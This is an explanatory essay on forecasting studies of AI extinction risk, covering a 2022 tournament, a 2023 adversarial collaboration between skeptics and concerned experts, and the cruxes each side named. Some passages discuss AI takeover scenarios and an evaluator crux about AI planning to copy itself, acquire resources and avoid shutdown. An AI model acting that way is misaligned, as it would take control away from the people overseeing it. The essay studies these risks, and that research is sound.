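The Olympiad result surprised both groups most. The four outcomes were far from independent, because general improvements in language models helped with all four. Multiplying their probabilities as if they were independent would make the results about 65 times as likely under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. The experts seem to have had a better idea of how fast AI would improve, though still not a good one.

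The experts were less accurate than the superforecasters about climate technology. The median expert expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster expected $4.50. It actually cost $7.50. Experts also predicted that machines would remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while superforecasters predicted 0.32 million. The actual amount was 0.01 million. On both these questions and the AI ones, the experts expected faster technological change than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate only about AI.

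Across all 38 questions, the groups were about equally accurate. Both did much better than educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other extending the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that the rules were hard to beat because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of many people's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but even the median did not clearly beat extending the trend.

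Short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with estimates of long-run risk, so the best forecasters were neither the least nor the most worried about AI. The experts made better forecasts of AI progress, and the superforecasters had an older record on short-range geopolitical questions, but each is only a weak reason to adopt that group's estimate of extinction risk.

The lack of correlation does not show that both sides are equally likely to be right about the danger. The participants most and least worried about AI had given similar answers to most of the short-range questions, so their scores on those questions were unlikely to differ much. Karger had expected this. The early part of an exponential curve is hard to distinguish from a flat line, and someone can predict the next benchmark score correctly without knowing whether society will control later systems.

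Questions that resolve in 2030 may be a little more informative. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Experts put the probability at 9% and superforecasters at 1%. If he does, the superforecasters will have been more wrong than the experts about the speed of progress, but many of them could still expect people to handle AGI safely.

Even the end of the century might not settle the disagreement. The experts gave a 97% probability that AI will not have caused human extinction by 2100, and the superforecasters gave 99.62%. That outcome is only 1.03 times as likely on the superforecasters' view as on the experts', so it would be almost no evidence that the superforecasters were right.

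Karger advises people who need a number now to test their decision with both 0.3% and 3%. If both lead to the same choice, it doesn't matter for that decision which group is right. If the choice changes, as some results did in a study of whether faster scientific progress is worth its risks, people should be less confident in the decision.

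## The 2023 adversarial collaboration between AI skeptics and concerned experts

If Karger and colleagues saw views change so little in the 2022 tournament because participants engaged too little, a smaller group with more time and help should have changed their views more. The Forecasting Research Institute tried this from 1 April to 31 May 2023 in an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree jointly design the questions that could settle their dispute. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports the full results, and a peer-reviewed version appeared in *Risk Analysis* in December 2025.

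### Recruitment and activities

All 11 skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, had taken part in the tournament, where they put the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 below 1% and explained their forecasts well. For the concerned group, the organizers wanted people who would probably give an estimate above 10% and would cooperate with opponents. They began with suggestions from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, then searched more widely among AI safety researchers and generalists who knew about AI. Several of the 11 they chose had good public records of short-range forecasting.

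The organizers paid participants by the hour, for up to ten hours a week. The median skeptic worked 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31, partly because skeptics had more to study. The skeptics read Holden Karnofsky's "Most Important Century" essays and other texts that Open Philanthropy staff recommended. Most of them also attended three one-hour sessions with AI risk specialists from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency. This imbalance made the project a better test of whether the case for concern persuades skeptics than of the reverse. Concerned participants might have changed their views more if they had spent another 50 hours reading the best skeptical writing.

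Most of the discussion took place on a private forum. Moderators started threads on the main disagreements and stepped in a few times when people became combative. Every two weeks, each participant also had a video call with someone from the other group. The two summarized each other's views and then looked for cruxes that would resolve by 2030.

Moderators ran about 35 of these one-hour calls, and a few others took place without a moderator. There were 121 possible pairs of one skeptic and one concerned participant, so most pairs never had a call. A typical skeptic spent perhaps three or four of the 80 hours in one-to-one conversation. The results are therefore mainly evidence about the effects of reading, writing and forecasting, and only weak evidence about the effects of long conversations.

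### Who moved and why

The median estimates moved only a little, from 0.10% to 0.12% among the skeptics and from 25% to 20% among the concerned. The individual changes are more informative, because the median in a group of 11 is one person's answer. If the concerned participant in the middle of the group had not moved, the median would have stayed at 25%, even though five others also lowered their estimates. The skeptics' rise also depended on one person.

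| Group | Start | End | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 65% | 55% | More weight on an AI takeover that leaves some people alive |
| Concerned | 60% | 30% | Growing public and official attention to AI risk |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | Relevant people took the risk more seriously than expected |
| Concerned | 22.9% | 17.5% | *Homo sapiens* was less deadly to other human species than the participant had thought |
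| Concerned | 21% | 18% | Had not considered regulation before |
| Concerned | 4% | 2.4% | None |
| Skeptic | 3% | 2% | Up after a discussion of instrumental convergence, then down because regulation might stall AI |
| Skeptic | 1.5% | 1% | Consistency with another of their forecasts |
| Skeptic | 0.4% | 1.1% | A dangerous transition to AI control; AI might not care about people at all |
| Skeptic | 0.2% | 0.1% | Had been giving a deliberately high figure |
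| Skeptic | 0.1% | 0.12% | Uncertainty about progress; people may come to depend on AI in risky settings |
| Skeptic | 0.1% | 0.2% | A closer reading of the definition; AI developers' own worries |
| Skeptic | 0.1% | 0.02% | Down without explanation, then partly back up because most others were higher |
| Skeptic | 0.05% | 0.07% | 77 years is a long time |
| Skeptic | 0.000001% | 0.0001% | Expected to raise the estimate later anyway |

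Five concerned participants and one skeptic did not change their estimates, and another skeptic only corrected a typing error. No concerned participant became more worried. Five skeptics' estimates rose and four fell. The skeptics' mean estimate fell from 0.54% to 0.46% but their median rose, so it is unclear whether they moved towards the concerned side as a group.

The concerned group's estimates fell by a total of 55 percentage points, and 38 of those came from the three participants who cited the reaction to AI risk after GPT-4. None of the three credited a skeptic, but the skeptics had been arguing that societies respond to dangers as they appear, and the news that spring was evidence for this. One of the three had left regulation out of their original reasoning and had since thought about it "a bit more deeply". The debates may have prompted this, since people don't always remember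 where an idea came from.

Two participants clearly said that discussing the arguments had changed their estimate, but neither is a simple case of persuasion. The concerned participant who went from 65% to 55% now gave a 10% chance to an AI takeover that did not cause extinction. This person probably feared AI taking control about as much as before, but had moved ten points to an outcome that the study didn't count. The skeptic who started at 3% became more worried after a conversation about instrumental convergence, partly because the other person's estimate was higher than expected. Later, this skeptic came to expect regulation to restrict open-source work and slow the technology, and ended below 3%, so the first and last forecasts alone don't show the temporary rise in concern.

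The most extreme skeptic in the table changed their forecast for a reason that had little to do with AI. On a call, this participant asked how likely events over the next seven years were to change their forecast, and answered about 50%, with any change almost certainly upwards. They then saw the inconsistency ("maybe that means my forecast is too low") and raised the forecast tenfold. They later raised it tenfold again with, by their own account, "very little in the way of logic". In log odds, this was the largest deliberate change in the project, which is a reason to be careful with log odds at very low probabilities, where people may add or remove a zero almost casually.

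### Whether the two sides understood each other

After the project, the organizers asked everyone to name the three best arguments on each side. Rosenberg and colleagues grouped the answers into themes, most of which appeared in both sides' accounts.

| Argument | Side that made it | Did the other side list it? |
|---|---|---|
| Many things would have to go wrong by 2100 | Skeptics | Yes |
| Killing everyone is hard | Skeptics | Yes |
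| Theory should count for little without real examples | Skeptics | Yes |
| People will probably solve alignment and control | Skeptics | Roughly |
| There is little evidence that AI would want to harm many people | Skeptics | No |
| 2100 is too soon for AI that dangerous | Skeptics | No |
| Many things would have to go right for humanity to survive | Concerned | No |
| Past frequencies are a poor guide to a new technology | Concerned | Yes |
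| Progress is fast | Concerned | Yes |
| Instrumental convergence is likely | Concerned | Yes |
| Nobody knows how to solve alignment | Concerned | Yes |
| Competition makes developers less careful | Concerned | Yes |

A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's online summary noticed that the skeptics had missed the first argument on the concerned group's own list, that survival requires many things to go right. This omission is significant because that argument directly answers the skeptics' leading one. The concerned group's two omissions matter less. At least one concerned participant did mention the delays in bringing AI into the economy, which are part of the case that 2100 is too soon.

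Rosenberg and colleagues call this "moderate" evidence against misunderstanding in their summary and "strong" evidence in their conclusion. "Moderate" seems right, because the researchers matched the themes themselves, and after eight weeks on the same forum, participants could repeat an opponent's phrases without seeing why anyone found them convincing. A harder test would mix real skeptics' statements with concerned participants' imitations of them and ask other skeptics to pick out the imitations. Another test would ask participants to predict how an opponent would answer a question the group had not yet discussed.

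Some participants thought the other side had misunderstood them. Seven of the 11 skeptics were satisfied with the concerned group and one was dissatisfied. Six of the concerned participants were satisfied with the skeptics and three were not.

A list of someone's arguments can leave out how they lead to that person's risk estimate, as one recorded call shows. In it, a concerned participant, whom the researchers call Wesley, questioned a skeptic they call Blake. Blake accepted that AI might become far more capable than people, doubted that existing safeguards were sufficient, and did not know whether anyone would invent better ones in time. Wesley agreed with all of this but could not see how it led to Blake's estimate of about one in a thousand.

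The moderator suggested that Blake was reserving most of the probability for possibilities that nobody had thought of, and Blake said this might be fair. Wesley then asked why nearly all of those possibilities should turn out well for humans, but they had run out of time.

Wesley knew Blake's arguments but couldn't see how they led to Blake's number. The two apparently gave the same considerations different weights, which is also how Carlsmith explained much of the disagreement with the superforecasters. The end-of-project survey did not test whether participants understood each other's weights. Blake and Wesley had only just found the source of their disagreement when the call ended, so longer calls might have achieved more.

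### Where they agreed

Both groups expected AI to surpass people at nearly all economically relevant cognitive work by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% and 88%. AI would count as "powerful" only if more than 60% of a panel of US economists agreed that it had reached this level.

They also gave similar answers about the next thousand years. At one participant's suggestion, the organizers asked for the chance that AI would cause human extinction, the loss of more than half the population, or very low well-being. Well-being counted as very low if people in the median country rated their lives below 4 on a scale from 0 to 10, compared with about 5.7 in 2020–2022.

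| When the first bad outcome occurs | Concerned (median) | Skeptics (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not within 1,000 years | 60% | 70% |

(Medians need not add up to 100%.) Subtracting the last row from 100% gives the headline figures, a 40% chance of severe harm according to the concerned group and 30% according to the skeptics. *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (80,000 Hours, 2024) led with this result and said that even some skeptics see a real chance of catastrophe within 1,000 years.

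The similar totals may hide a disagreement about what the harm would be. The skeptics' 7.6% for the period before 2100 consisted almost entirely of outcomes that humanity would survive. Their median estimates for AI-caused extinction through deliberate human misuse, an AI's own intention, or accident add up to less than 0.1%. They gave 4% to very low well-being caused by human misuse, such as a global surveillance state, and 2.5% to very low well-being caused by AI itself. The concerned group gave about 15% to extinction and only about 3% to very low well-being. The researchers did not ask for the same breakdown after 2100, so we don't know whether the skeptics expected extinction or a long period of misery after that date.

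Forecasters also probably can't put much thought into a prediction for the year 3023. Still, the answers show that the skeptics, as a group, did not expect AI to stay harmless. Several called their own estimates worryingly high, and one said that skeptics considered a 1% risk high.

### How fast AI would change the world

Both groups forecast when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future and have at least as much power over people as people had over other species in 2023. The concerned group's median date was 2045 and the skeptics' was 2450. Three skeptics answered "never". Some participants did not think this displacement would necessarily be bad.

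The researchers called three skeptics to ask why there would be a gap of several centuries between powerful AI and AI dominance. In these calls and on the forum, the skeptics gave several reasons. AI that could do 95% of cognitive work might still fail at important remaining tasks, as self-driving cars had. Physical skills tend to be harder for machines than abstract reasoning, and an AI would need physical skills to control resources. AI might also run short of useful training data, or people might choose not to deploy it widely.

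The survey's other questions suggest that the concerned group expected more extreme outcomes in both directions.

| Outcome by 2100 | Concerned (median) | Skeptics (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Powerful AI in use, well-being above 8 out of 10 | 38% | 13.5% |
| Powerful AI in use, well-being between 4 and 8 | 10% | 25.5% |
| Powerful AI exists but is not in wide use | 4% | 20.4% |
| Powerful AI deliberately causes extinction | 12% | 0.02% |

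The concerned group were far more afraid of extinction than the skeptics, but they were also almost three times as likely to expect a world happier on average than any country is today, so it is misleading to call them pessimists and the skeptics optimists. The skeptics mostly expected the world of 2100 to be recognizable, which almost guarantees a low estimate of extinction risk. That expectation also helps explain why arguments about how alignment could fail changed their views so little. Someone who expects AI to change the world slowly can accept that alignment is difficult and still expect people to have time to correct their mistakes.

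### Killing everyone

The skeptics repeatedly pointed out that people live everywhere. One mentioned Iqaluit, a Canadian Arctic city of nearly 10,000 people that outsiders can reach only by air or sea. Another noted that more than 7 million people in Papua New Guinea live in rural areas at subsistence level, enough on their own to keep the world's population well above 1 million, the study's threshold for collapse. Several skeptics thought that nuclear war or an engineered disease might kill most people but would be very unlikely to kill everyone.

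Concerned participants replied that these examples assume an opponent with roughly human abilities. A much more capable AI, they argued, could first reshape the world so that fewer people lived beyond its reach, and might find methods no human has thought of. It might also kill people without intending to, as a side effect of taking over land, energy and materials. Blake answered that humans kill the cockroaches in their kitchens, but no society has tried to eradicate every cockroach on Earth. On this view, even a hostile AI would have little reason to hunt down the last survivors.

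The two sides also disagreed about whether anyone would stop such an AI before it became that powerful. A skeptic compared humanity to an immune system that attacks each new threat. A concerned participant pointed to the near misses of the Cold War and the slow response to climate change.

### Arguments with many steps

Skeptics said that extinction requires a long series of unlikely events, while concerned participants said the same about survival. One participant, Teshi, called these approaches "default-success" and "default-failure".

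The choice can greatly change the estimated risk. Suppose extinction requires five independent events, each with a 50% chance. The risk is then about 3%. If survival requires five such events instead, the risk is about 97%. The calculations differ only in which outcome occurs when any one step fails. More debate about the individual steps won't settle which calculation to use.

Rosenberg and colleagues describe a difference in worldview, in which the concerned group put more weight on theoretical arguments with multiple steps and the skeptics doubted that such arguments help forecast the future. Readers of the institute's summary questioned this. One pointed out that nobody knew whether the concerned participants reasoned this way about other subjects or only about AI, where it might be special pleading. Another thought the difference came from the debate itself, because skeptics can point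 to a history without AI catastrophes, while anyone who predicts one has to rely on theory.

A third reader accepted that explanation but thought it did not help the concerned side, because complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong and this one had failed to persuade intelligent people with good forecasting records. The reader added that AI safety researchers have a personal stake in the conclusion, since their work would be among the most important in history if they were right.

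This is a fair reason for someone with a high estimate to lower it somewhat, much as Carlsmith did, although good short-range forecasters may have no special skill at forecasting 2100. The skeptics' own experience may also have biased them, because forecasters who have succeeded by betting against dramatic change tend to expect less of it. The researchers proposed repeating the exercise on other topics, which would show whether people who trust long arguments about AI also trust them on other subjects.

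### Objections to the study

The study's strict definition of existential catastrophe might explain some of the disagreement, but most of it remained when the question no longer required the end of humanity. One skeptic doubled their estimate partly after noticing that a disaster before 2100 would count even if humanity died out much later. The organizers also asked for the chance that AI would kill more than 60% of people within a five-year period before 2100. The concerned median was 32% and the skeptics' was 1%. This gap is 3.8 in log odds, compared with 5.3 for existential catastrophe at the end of the project, so the strict definition accounts for over a quarter of the disagreement on that scale. In percentage points, the gap is larger for the 60% question, at 31.

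A sample of 22 is too small to measure a modest shift, such as a typical skeptic going from 0.1% to 0.2%, but it can rule out a large one. None of the 11 skeptics finished with an estimate above 2%. If a quarter of all such skeptics would end up at 5% or more after the same reading, calls and debates, there would be only about a 4% chance of finding none among 11.

Two groups chosen for their extreme views can seem to converge when they are asked again, but much of that effect had probably already occurred before the first forecast in this study. The organizers picked the skeptics for their answers in 2022 and the concerned group mostly by reputation, then asked everyone afresh in April 2023.

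A more serious problem is that the participants were unrepresentative, since most had already heard and rejected the other side's main arguments. An expert who starts at 3%, or who has never thought about the question, might respond differently, as newcomers seemed to do in Gates's interviews and at the Harvard talk.

The lack of a control group also matters, even though forecasts changed little. The effects of news and debate could have canceled out, as they did for the skeptic who started at 3%.

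## Which events each side said would change its mind

Argument barely changed the 2023 participants' estimates, but they also spent much of the project working out which future events would change them. Together with the organizers, they came up with about 250 ideas for these events, called cruxes. Every two weeks, the organizers picked about 11 promising ones and turned them into questions that would have definite answers by 2030. This produced 33 "flash" questions, and participants spent about ten minutes on each. They spent about an hour on each of four other questions. Three of these were revised flash questions, and the fourth, about economic growth, ran to 2070.

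For each question, a participant gave the chance of the event (C) and the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 (U) if the event happened. The organizers then calculated the participant's estimate if it did not happen:

P(U | not C) = [P(U) − P(C) · P(U | C)] / [1 − P(C)].

Some combinations of answers are impossible. For example, someone might put the overall risk at 10%, give an event a 50% chance, and put the risk at 30% if the event happens. Their risk estimate if it doesn't happen would then have to be −10%. Rosenberg and colleagues dropped 13 incoherent answers, about 2% of the total.

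Most participants seem to have pictured the whole world in which the event occurred, including what led to it. A participant might therefore give a higher risk if the US passed strict AI laws, because Congress would probably act only after something alarming happened. The participant wouldn't necessarily think the laws themselves were harmful.

### Value of information

The value of information of a question is how much learning its answer is expected to change one person's belief. Rosenberg and colleagues measured the distance from an old estimate q to a new estimate p with a standard formula, the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

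D(p, q) = p · log(p/q) + (1 − p) · log[(1 − p)/(1 − q)].

They used base-10 logarithms. The value of information is the average distance over the two possible answers, weighted by how likely the person thinks each one is:

VOI = P(C) · D(P(U | C), P(U)) + P(not C) · D(P(U | not C), P(U)).

An event that would completely change someone's mind can still have a low value of information if it is unlikely. No question is worth more to a person than learning whether the catastrophe itself will happen, so researchers can express any question's value as a share of that maximum. The table applies these measures to the earlier example of a concerned participant at 25% and to Rosenberg and colleagues' matching example of a skeptic.

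| | Concerned | Skeptic |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate now | 25% | 1% |
| Chance of the event | 20% | 20% |
| Estimate if it happens | 6.2% | 3.37% |
| Estimate if it doesn't | 29.7% | 0.41% |
| Value of information | 0.0127 | 0.0023 |
| Share of the maximum | 5.2% | 9.5% |

Both sets of estimates average to their starting points: 0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%, and 0.2 × 3.37% + 0.8 × 0.41% = 1%. The concerned person expects to move by 0.2 × 18.8 + 0.8 × 4.7, or about 7.5 percentage points on average. The skeptic expects to move by 0.2 × 2.37 + 0.8 × 0.59, or about 0.95 points. The skeptic's shift is much smaller in points, but the event would resolve a larger share of the skeptic's uncertainty, because someone at 1% has less uncertainty to begin with.

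These figures roughly match the median participant's single best question in each group (5.29% and 9.53% of the maximum). Those medians are probably too high, because each person's best question is the highest of more than 30 scores, most of them from ten-minute forecasts, and some questions will have ranked highest because of careless answers.

### The two sides' strongest cruxes

The first three events in the table were among the most informative for the concerned group, and the last three were the most informative for the skeptics. All figures are group medians, so a group's two conditional estimates may not average to its overall estimate.

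| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance | Concerned: risk if yes / no | Skeptics: chance | Skeptics: risk if yes / no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 6% / 32% | 3% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| Two major powers declare war and fight for at least a year | 11.5% | 40% / 19% | 2% | 0.2% / 0.12% |
| Experts chosen by the concerned group accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 2% / 24% | 5% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
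| The median superforecaster from the 2022 tournament puts AI risk at 5% or more | 30% | 28% / 17% | 5% | 1% / 0.02% |
| Top superforecasters are at least 90% sure that technology able to cause extinction will exist by 2100 | 40% | 25% / 25% | 20% | 0.75% / 0.19% |
| AI, acting on its own, changes or heavily influences a democratic election | 2% | 20% / 21% | 0.3% | 1% / 0.1% |

Most of the concerned group's top questions were about alignment, while the skeptics wanted to know whether AI would seek power and whether anything could kill everyone. Both groups gave a theoretical solution to alignment a 5% chance. Such a solution would nearly eliminate the typical concerned participant's fear but leave the typical skeptic's estimate of the risk unchanged, so research that fully succeeded by one side's standards might do nothing to settle the dispute.

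Six questions had no value of information for the median person in either group, including whether the US economy would grow by at least 4% a year and whether the government would require testing of AI systems before release. A question has no value of information for someone who gives the same risk estimate whatever the answer. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab* data, a skeptic called Eve put the chance of a "yes" on a question about AI-assisted cyberattacks at 15% and gave a 3% risk estimate either way.

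The exact rankings are uncertain because each group had only 11 people. Rosenberg and colleagues drew many random samples from their participants to see how often the order changed. The concerned group's top few rankings changed little. The skeptics' top question ranked above each of the others in only about three-quarters of samples, and the order of their lower-ranked questions was mostly due to chance.

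### When one's peers change their minds

Of the questions due to be resolved by 2030, the most informative for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The skeptics would respond to a change of view among superforecasters, and the concerned to one among the alignment researchers Paul Christiano, Nate Soares, Neel Nanda, Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah. The concerned would also give some weight to superforecasters. Seven of the nine skeptics who answered the question about alignment researchers said a change in those researchers' views would make no difference.

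Rosenberg and colleagues think participants mostly treated a change of mind by people they trusted as a sign of new evidence, rather than simply deferring to them. That is reasonable, because if five researchers who have worried about AI for years all relax, they have probably learned something. A skeptic called Gus explained why a change of mind in the other camp wouldn't influence him in the same way: "They seem to think very differently to me". If their reasons did not convince Gus in 2023, their later reasons might not either.

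The peer questions provide little evidence about what would start a change, since the trusted peers would need their own reason to change their minds. The answers suggest that a superforecaster who became worried could influence other superforecasters more than an alignment researcher making the same case. An alignment researcher who became less worried may also be able to influence colleagues more than an outside skeptic could. Nobody in the project tested this with real messengers.

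### The best shared crux

A question can teach two people a lot and still leave them just as far apart. The value of discrimination is how much learning the answer is expected to narrow or widen the gap between them. For two estimates a and b, Rosenberg and colleagues measured disagreement as

J(a, b) = D(a, b) + D(b, a),

which works out as the gap in probability multiplied by the gap in log odds (again in base 10). The value of discrimination is the disagreement now minus the disagreement expected afterwards:

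VOD = J(now) − [w · J(if C) + (1 − w) · J(if not C)].

The weight w is a compromise between the two people's probabilities for the event, calculated from the geometric mean of their odds. If the result is positive, the event is a convergent crux and should narrow the gap, while a negative result marks a divergent crux, which should widen it.

The best convergent crux was whether the group now called METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar evaluator would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI can make workable plans to copy itself, acquire resources, and avoid being shut down outside a controlled setting. Counting both the flash and the longer version, this was the strongest convergent crux due by 2030 for 49 of the 121 pairs of a skeptic and a concerned participant. The median pair was Blake, the skeptic from the recorded call with Wesley, and a concerned participant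 called Yael.

| | Blake | Yael | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk estimate now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Chance of the finding | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Risk if an evaluator reports it | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Risk if none does | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

The combined chance of the finding is 22%. Rosenberg and colleagues applied the 5% fall in J to the gap in points and report that the expected gap falls from 22.7 points to 21.5. Averaging the two possible gaps directly gives about 21.7, so the expected narrowing is roughly one point by either method.

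If an evaluator reported the finding, Blake and Yael would disagree more than before, because Yael's estimate would rise by almost eight points and Blake's would hardly move. Their disagreement is expected to narrow because, more likely, seven years will pass without the finding and Yael will become less worried.

The median skeptic would react more strongly than Blake, raising their forecast from 0.1% to 1%, but gave the finding only a 1% chance of happening. James, a skeptic, said it might be true in a "Yes, but only barely" sense and would probably lead people to build better safeguards. Some concerned participants thought the finding would be mildly reassuring, since it would mean evaluators could catch dangerous abilities in time.

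### Why one event can't be expected to close a large gap

Participants can't coherently expect an event to move them very far. A skeptic whose current estimate is 0.1% can assign at most a 10% chance to having an estimate of 1% or more in 2030, because 10% of 1% already equals 0.1%.

Two people also can't expect an event to bring their estimates closer together if they agree on how likely it is. Suppose the more worried person would stay more worried whether or not the event happened. Each person's two possible estimates, weighted by the chance of each outcome, average to that person's current estimate. Because both people use the same weights, the expected gap in percentage points equals the current gap. Measured by J, the expected gap can stay the same or grow, but it can't shrink. A convergent crux therefore has to be an event whose likelihood the two people dispute, as Blake and Yael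 did.

An event could close most of a large gap between the two sides only if they disagreed very sharply about how likely it was. For example, an event might move everyone's estimate of the chance of catastrophe to 50% if it happened and to zero if it didn't. A concerned participant at 25% must then give that event a 50% chance, and a skeptic at 0.1% must give it 0.2%. They would have to disagree about the next few years as strongly as they disagree about the whole century. The Forecasting Research Institute similarly argues that if a single question could be expected to settle most of the dispute, the two sides would probably already disagree less.

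The groups disagreed sharply about how likely some events were. In the flash forecasts, the median probability of the evaluator's finding was 40% among the concerned and 1% among the skeptics. But the typical participant in either group didn't consider the finding close to decisive. Several events together might narrow the gap more than any one of them, but the organizers didn't ask for estimates conditional on combinations of events.

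A small expected change also doesn't rule out a large actual one. Rosenberg and colleagues recalculated how much the skeptics would learn from the evaluator question if the concerned group's probabilities for the finding were right. The median value of information was about 120 times what the skeptics expected.

### Events that would widen the gap

The most divergent crux was whether three of the five alignment researchers would halve their estimates. Riley, a concerned participant, started at 30% and would drop to 15% if they did or rise to 33.8% if they did not. Claire, a skeptic, would stay at 0.0000001% either way. Both thought the researchers would probably not become less worried, so the expected gap grows from 30 points to about 33.

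In other cases, people agree that an event matters but draw opposite conclusions from it. One question in the longer forecasts was whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070. The concerned group's median estimate was 43% and the skeptics' was 2%. Across both groups, ten people would become more worried if it happened, eight would become less worried and four would not change. Some thought such growth would show that people could control very powerful AI, while others thought it would show that dangerous AI was close.

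### Conditional trees

The 2023 cruxes were weak, but better questions may exist. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) looked for them by interviewing three superforecasters and 21 experts on AI and existential risk. Each person estimated the chance that AI would reduce the world's population below 5,000 by 2100, then named events that were at least 10% likely and would substantially change the estimate. Interviewees could also name an event that was likely enough only if an earlier one happened, such as an event for 2050 that depended on another by 2030. The result is a conditional tree, in which each branch has its own risk estimate.

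The team turned the interviews into 75 questions and had eight superforecasters rate them. It then compared 13 of these with ten of the most popular AI questions on two public forecasting platforms. Nine of the 13 had a higher value of information than every popular question. Those due by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones, and the difference was statistically significant.

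The most informative question for 2030 was whether AI systems would take away many people's basic freedoms, for example by keeping at least 5% of a country's voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election. It scored 3.55% of the maximum. A question for 2050, about AI causing large-scale deaths followed by an ineffectual response, scored 6.34%. The most informative popular question scored 0.28%.

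Popular questions are an easy standard to beat, because platform users mostly don't choose them for what they reveal about extinction. With only eight raters, one or two people can also change an average a lot. All the raters in this comparison were fairly skeptical superforecasters, so the scores show what would inform skeptics, which may differ from what would bring them closer to the concerned. As in 2023, superforecasters preferred questions about concrete harm, while experts put more weight on advanced capabilities and on whether alignment had succeeded.

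Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) asked the public four of the most informative questions and how likely catastrophe would be if each event did or didn't happen. The answers can show which events matter to whom, but two people may break the problem down so differently that they share few events. The Effective Altruism Forum essay *conditional forecasting as model parameterization* suggests borrowing another person's breakdown and filling in your own probabilities. The superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's report did this with its six premises.

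### The 2030 questions in late 2026

Events have already met the terms of at least one 2023 question, which was whether AI would be responsible by 2030 for solving the Collatz conjecture, an open problem on David Hilbert's list, or an open Millennium Prize problem. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had settled the Millennium problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*. In November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with the company's Claude model, proved the Riemann hypothesis, which is on both lists. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that independent mathematicians confirmed the proof with several computer checkers.

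The skeptics' median forecast gave AI a 20% chance of solving such a problem and the concerned group's gave it 10%, so the skeptics' forecast was closer. But the outcome made almost no difference to either group's risk estimates. The median skeptic's estimate was 0.12% if AI solved such a problem and 0.10% if not, and the concerned group's medians were 20% and 23.75%. The question also didn't account for how soon AI solved a problem. Someone who expected one solution in late 2029 might reasonably react more strongly to two in 2026.

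Another 2023 question was whether AI could reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code, and the answer may be close to yes. The Riemann proof is 17 million lines long in Lean, a programming language for checking mathematics. Williams thinks that is probably more Lean than humans have ever written. But one proof doesn't show that AI can reliably write ordinary software without bugs. This question also had no value of information for the median skeptic.

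The skeptics' two strongest cruxes depend on what superforecasters say in 2030. An evaluator could report the three dangerous abilities at any time. The gap between the two sides would narrow most if no evaluator did, but nobody can confirm that until the end of 2030.

No one seems to have checked whether the participants changed their estimates as they said they would. McCaslin and colleagues list such a check as future work for when questions begin to resolve in 2030. Asking the 22 participants now about the mathematics results would reveal little, because the changes they predicted were tiny and three years of other news would obscure them. A better test would use a larger group and events that people expect to change their estimates a lot, with new estimates collected within days of each event.

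There is some reason to doubt these predictions. The concerned group's median risk estimate was 25% if at least 15% of Americans named AI as the country's most important problem by 2030, and 20.5% if they did not. But growing attention to AI risk in spring 2023 led three concerned participants to lower their estimates. The forecast and the reaction could be consistent, since widespread alarm in 2030 might mean that something had gone badly wrong.

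Thinking time also made a large difference to the estimates. One question asked whether AI would cause two disasters by 2030, the second worse than the first. The concerned group's median estimate of the risk if this happened was 37% after about ten minutes of thought, and 17% on the version they considered for about an hour.

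## Adversarial collaborations in other sciences

Scientists in other fields have also said in advance what would change their minds, and many then explained the result away when it came. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman noticed this in the early 1980s while studying visual perception with his wife, Anne Treisman. They disagreed about the role of attention, so Kahneman designed experiments that Treisman agreed would contradict her theory if they came out as he expected. They did, and each time she explained within minutes why the result fitted her view. Kahneman did the same when she designed a test that went against him, and he joked in *Adversarial Collaboration*, a 2022 lecture, that an unwelcome result adds 15 points to a person's IQ.

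He thinks this happens because people normally reason forward, from a theory to its predictions. Before a test, they would have to think of an extra assumption to see how the theory could survive an unfavorable result, and it is easier to concede that the test is fair. Once they know the result, they can work backward to the assumption they need. If he is right, the participants in the 2023 AI collaboration could have been sincere about which events would change their estimates and still not change those estimates if those events happen.

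### The Linda experiments

Kahneman came to dislike the usual exchange of critiques and replies, which he called "angry science", and began inviting critics to run experiments with him. Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman describe one of these projects in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (2001). The project led them to revise a protocol Kahneman had already developed.

The dispute was about Linda, a fictional philosophy graduate who cares about social justice. Most people think she is more likely to be a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. She can't be, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Kahneman and Amos Tversky thought people were judging by resemblance, and Linda sounds like a feminist. Ralph Hertwig thought the mistake should disappear when researchers ask how many out of 100 people like Linda fit each description.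 If it didn't, some people might be reading "bank tellers and feminists" as everyone in either group, as in "we invited friends and colleagues".

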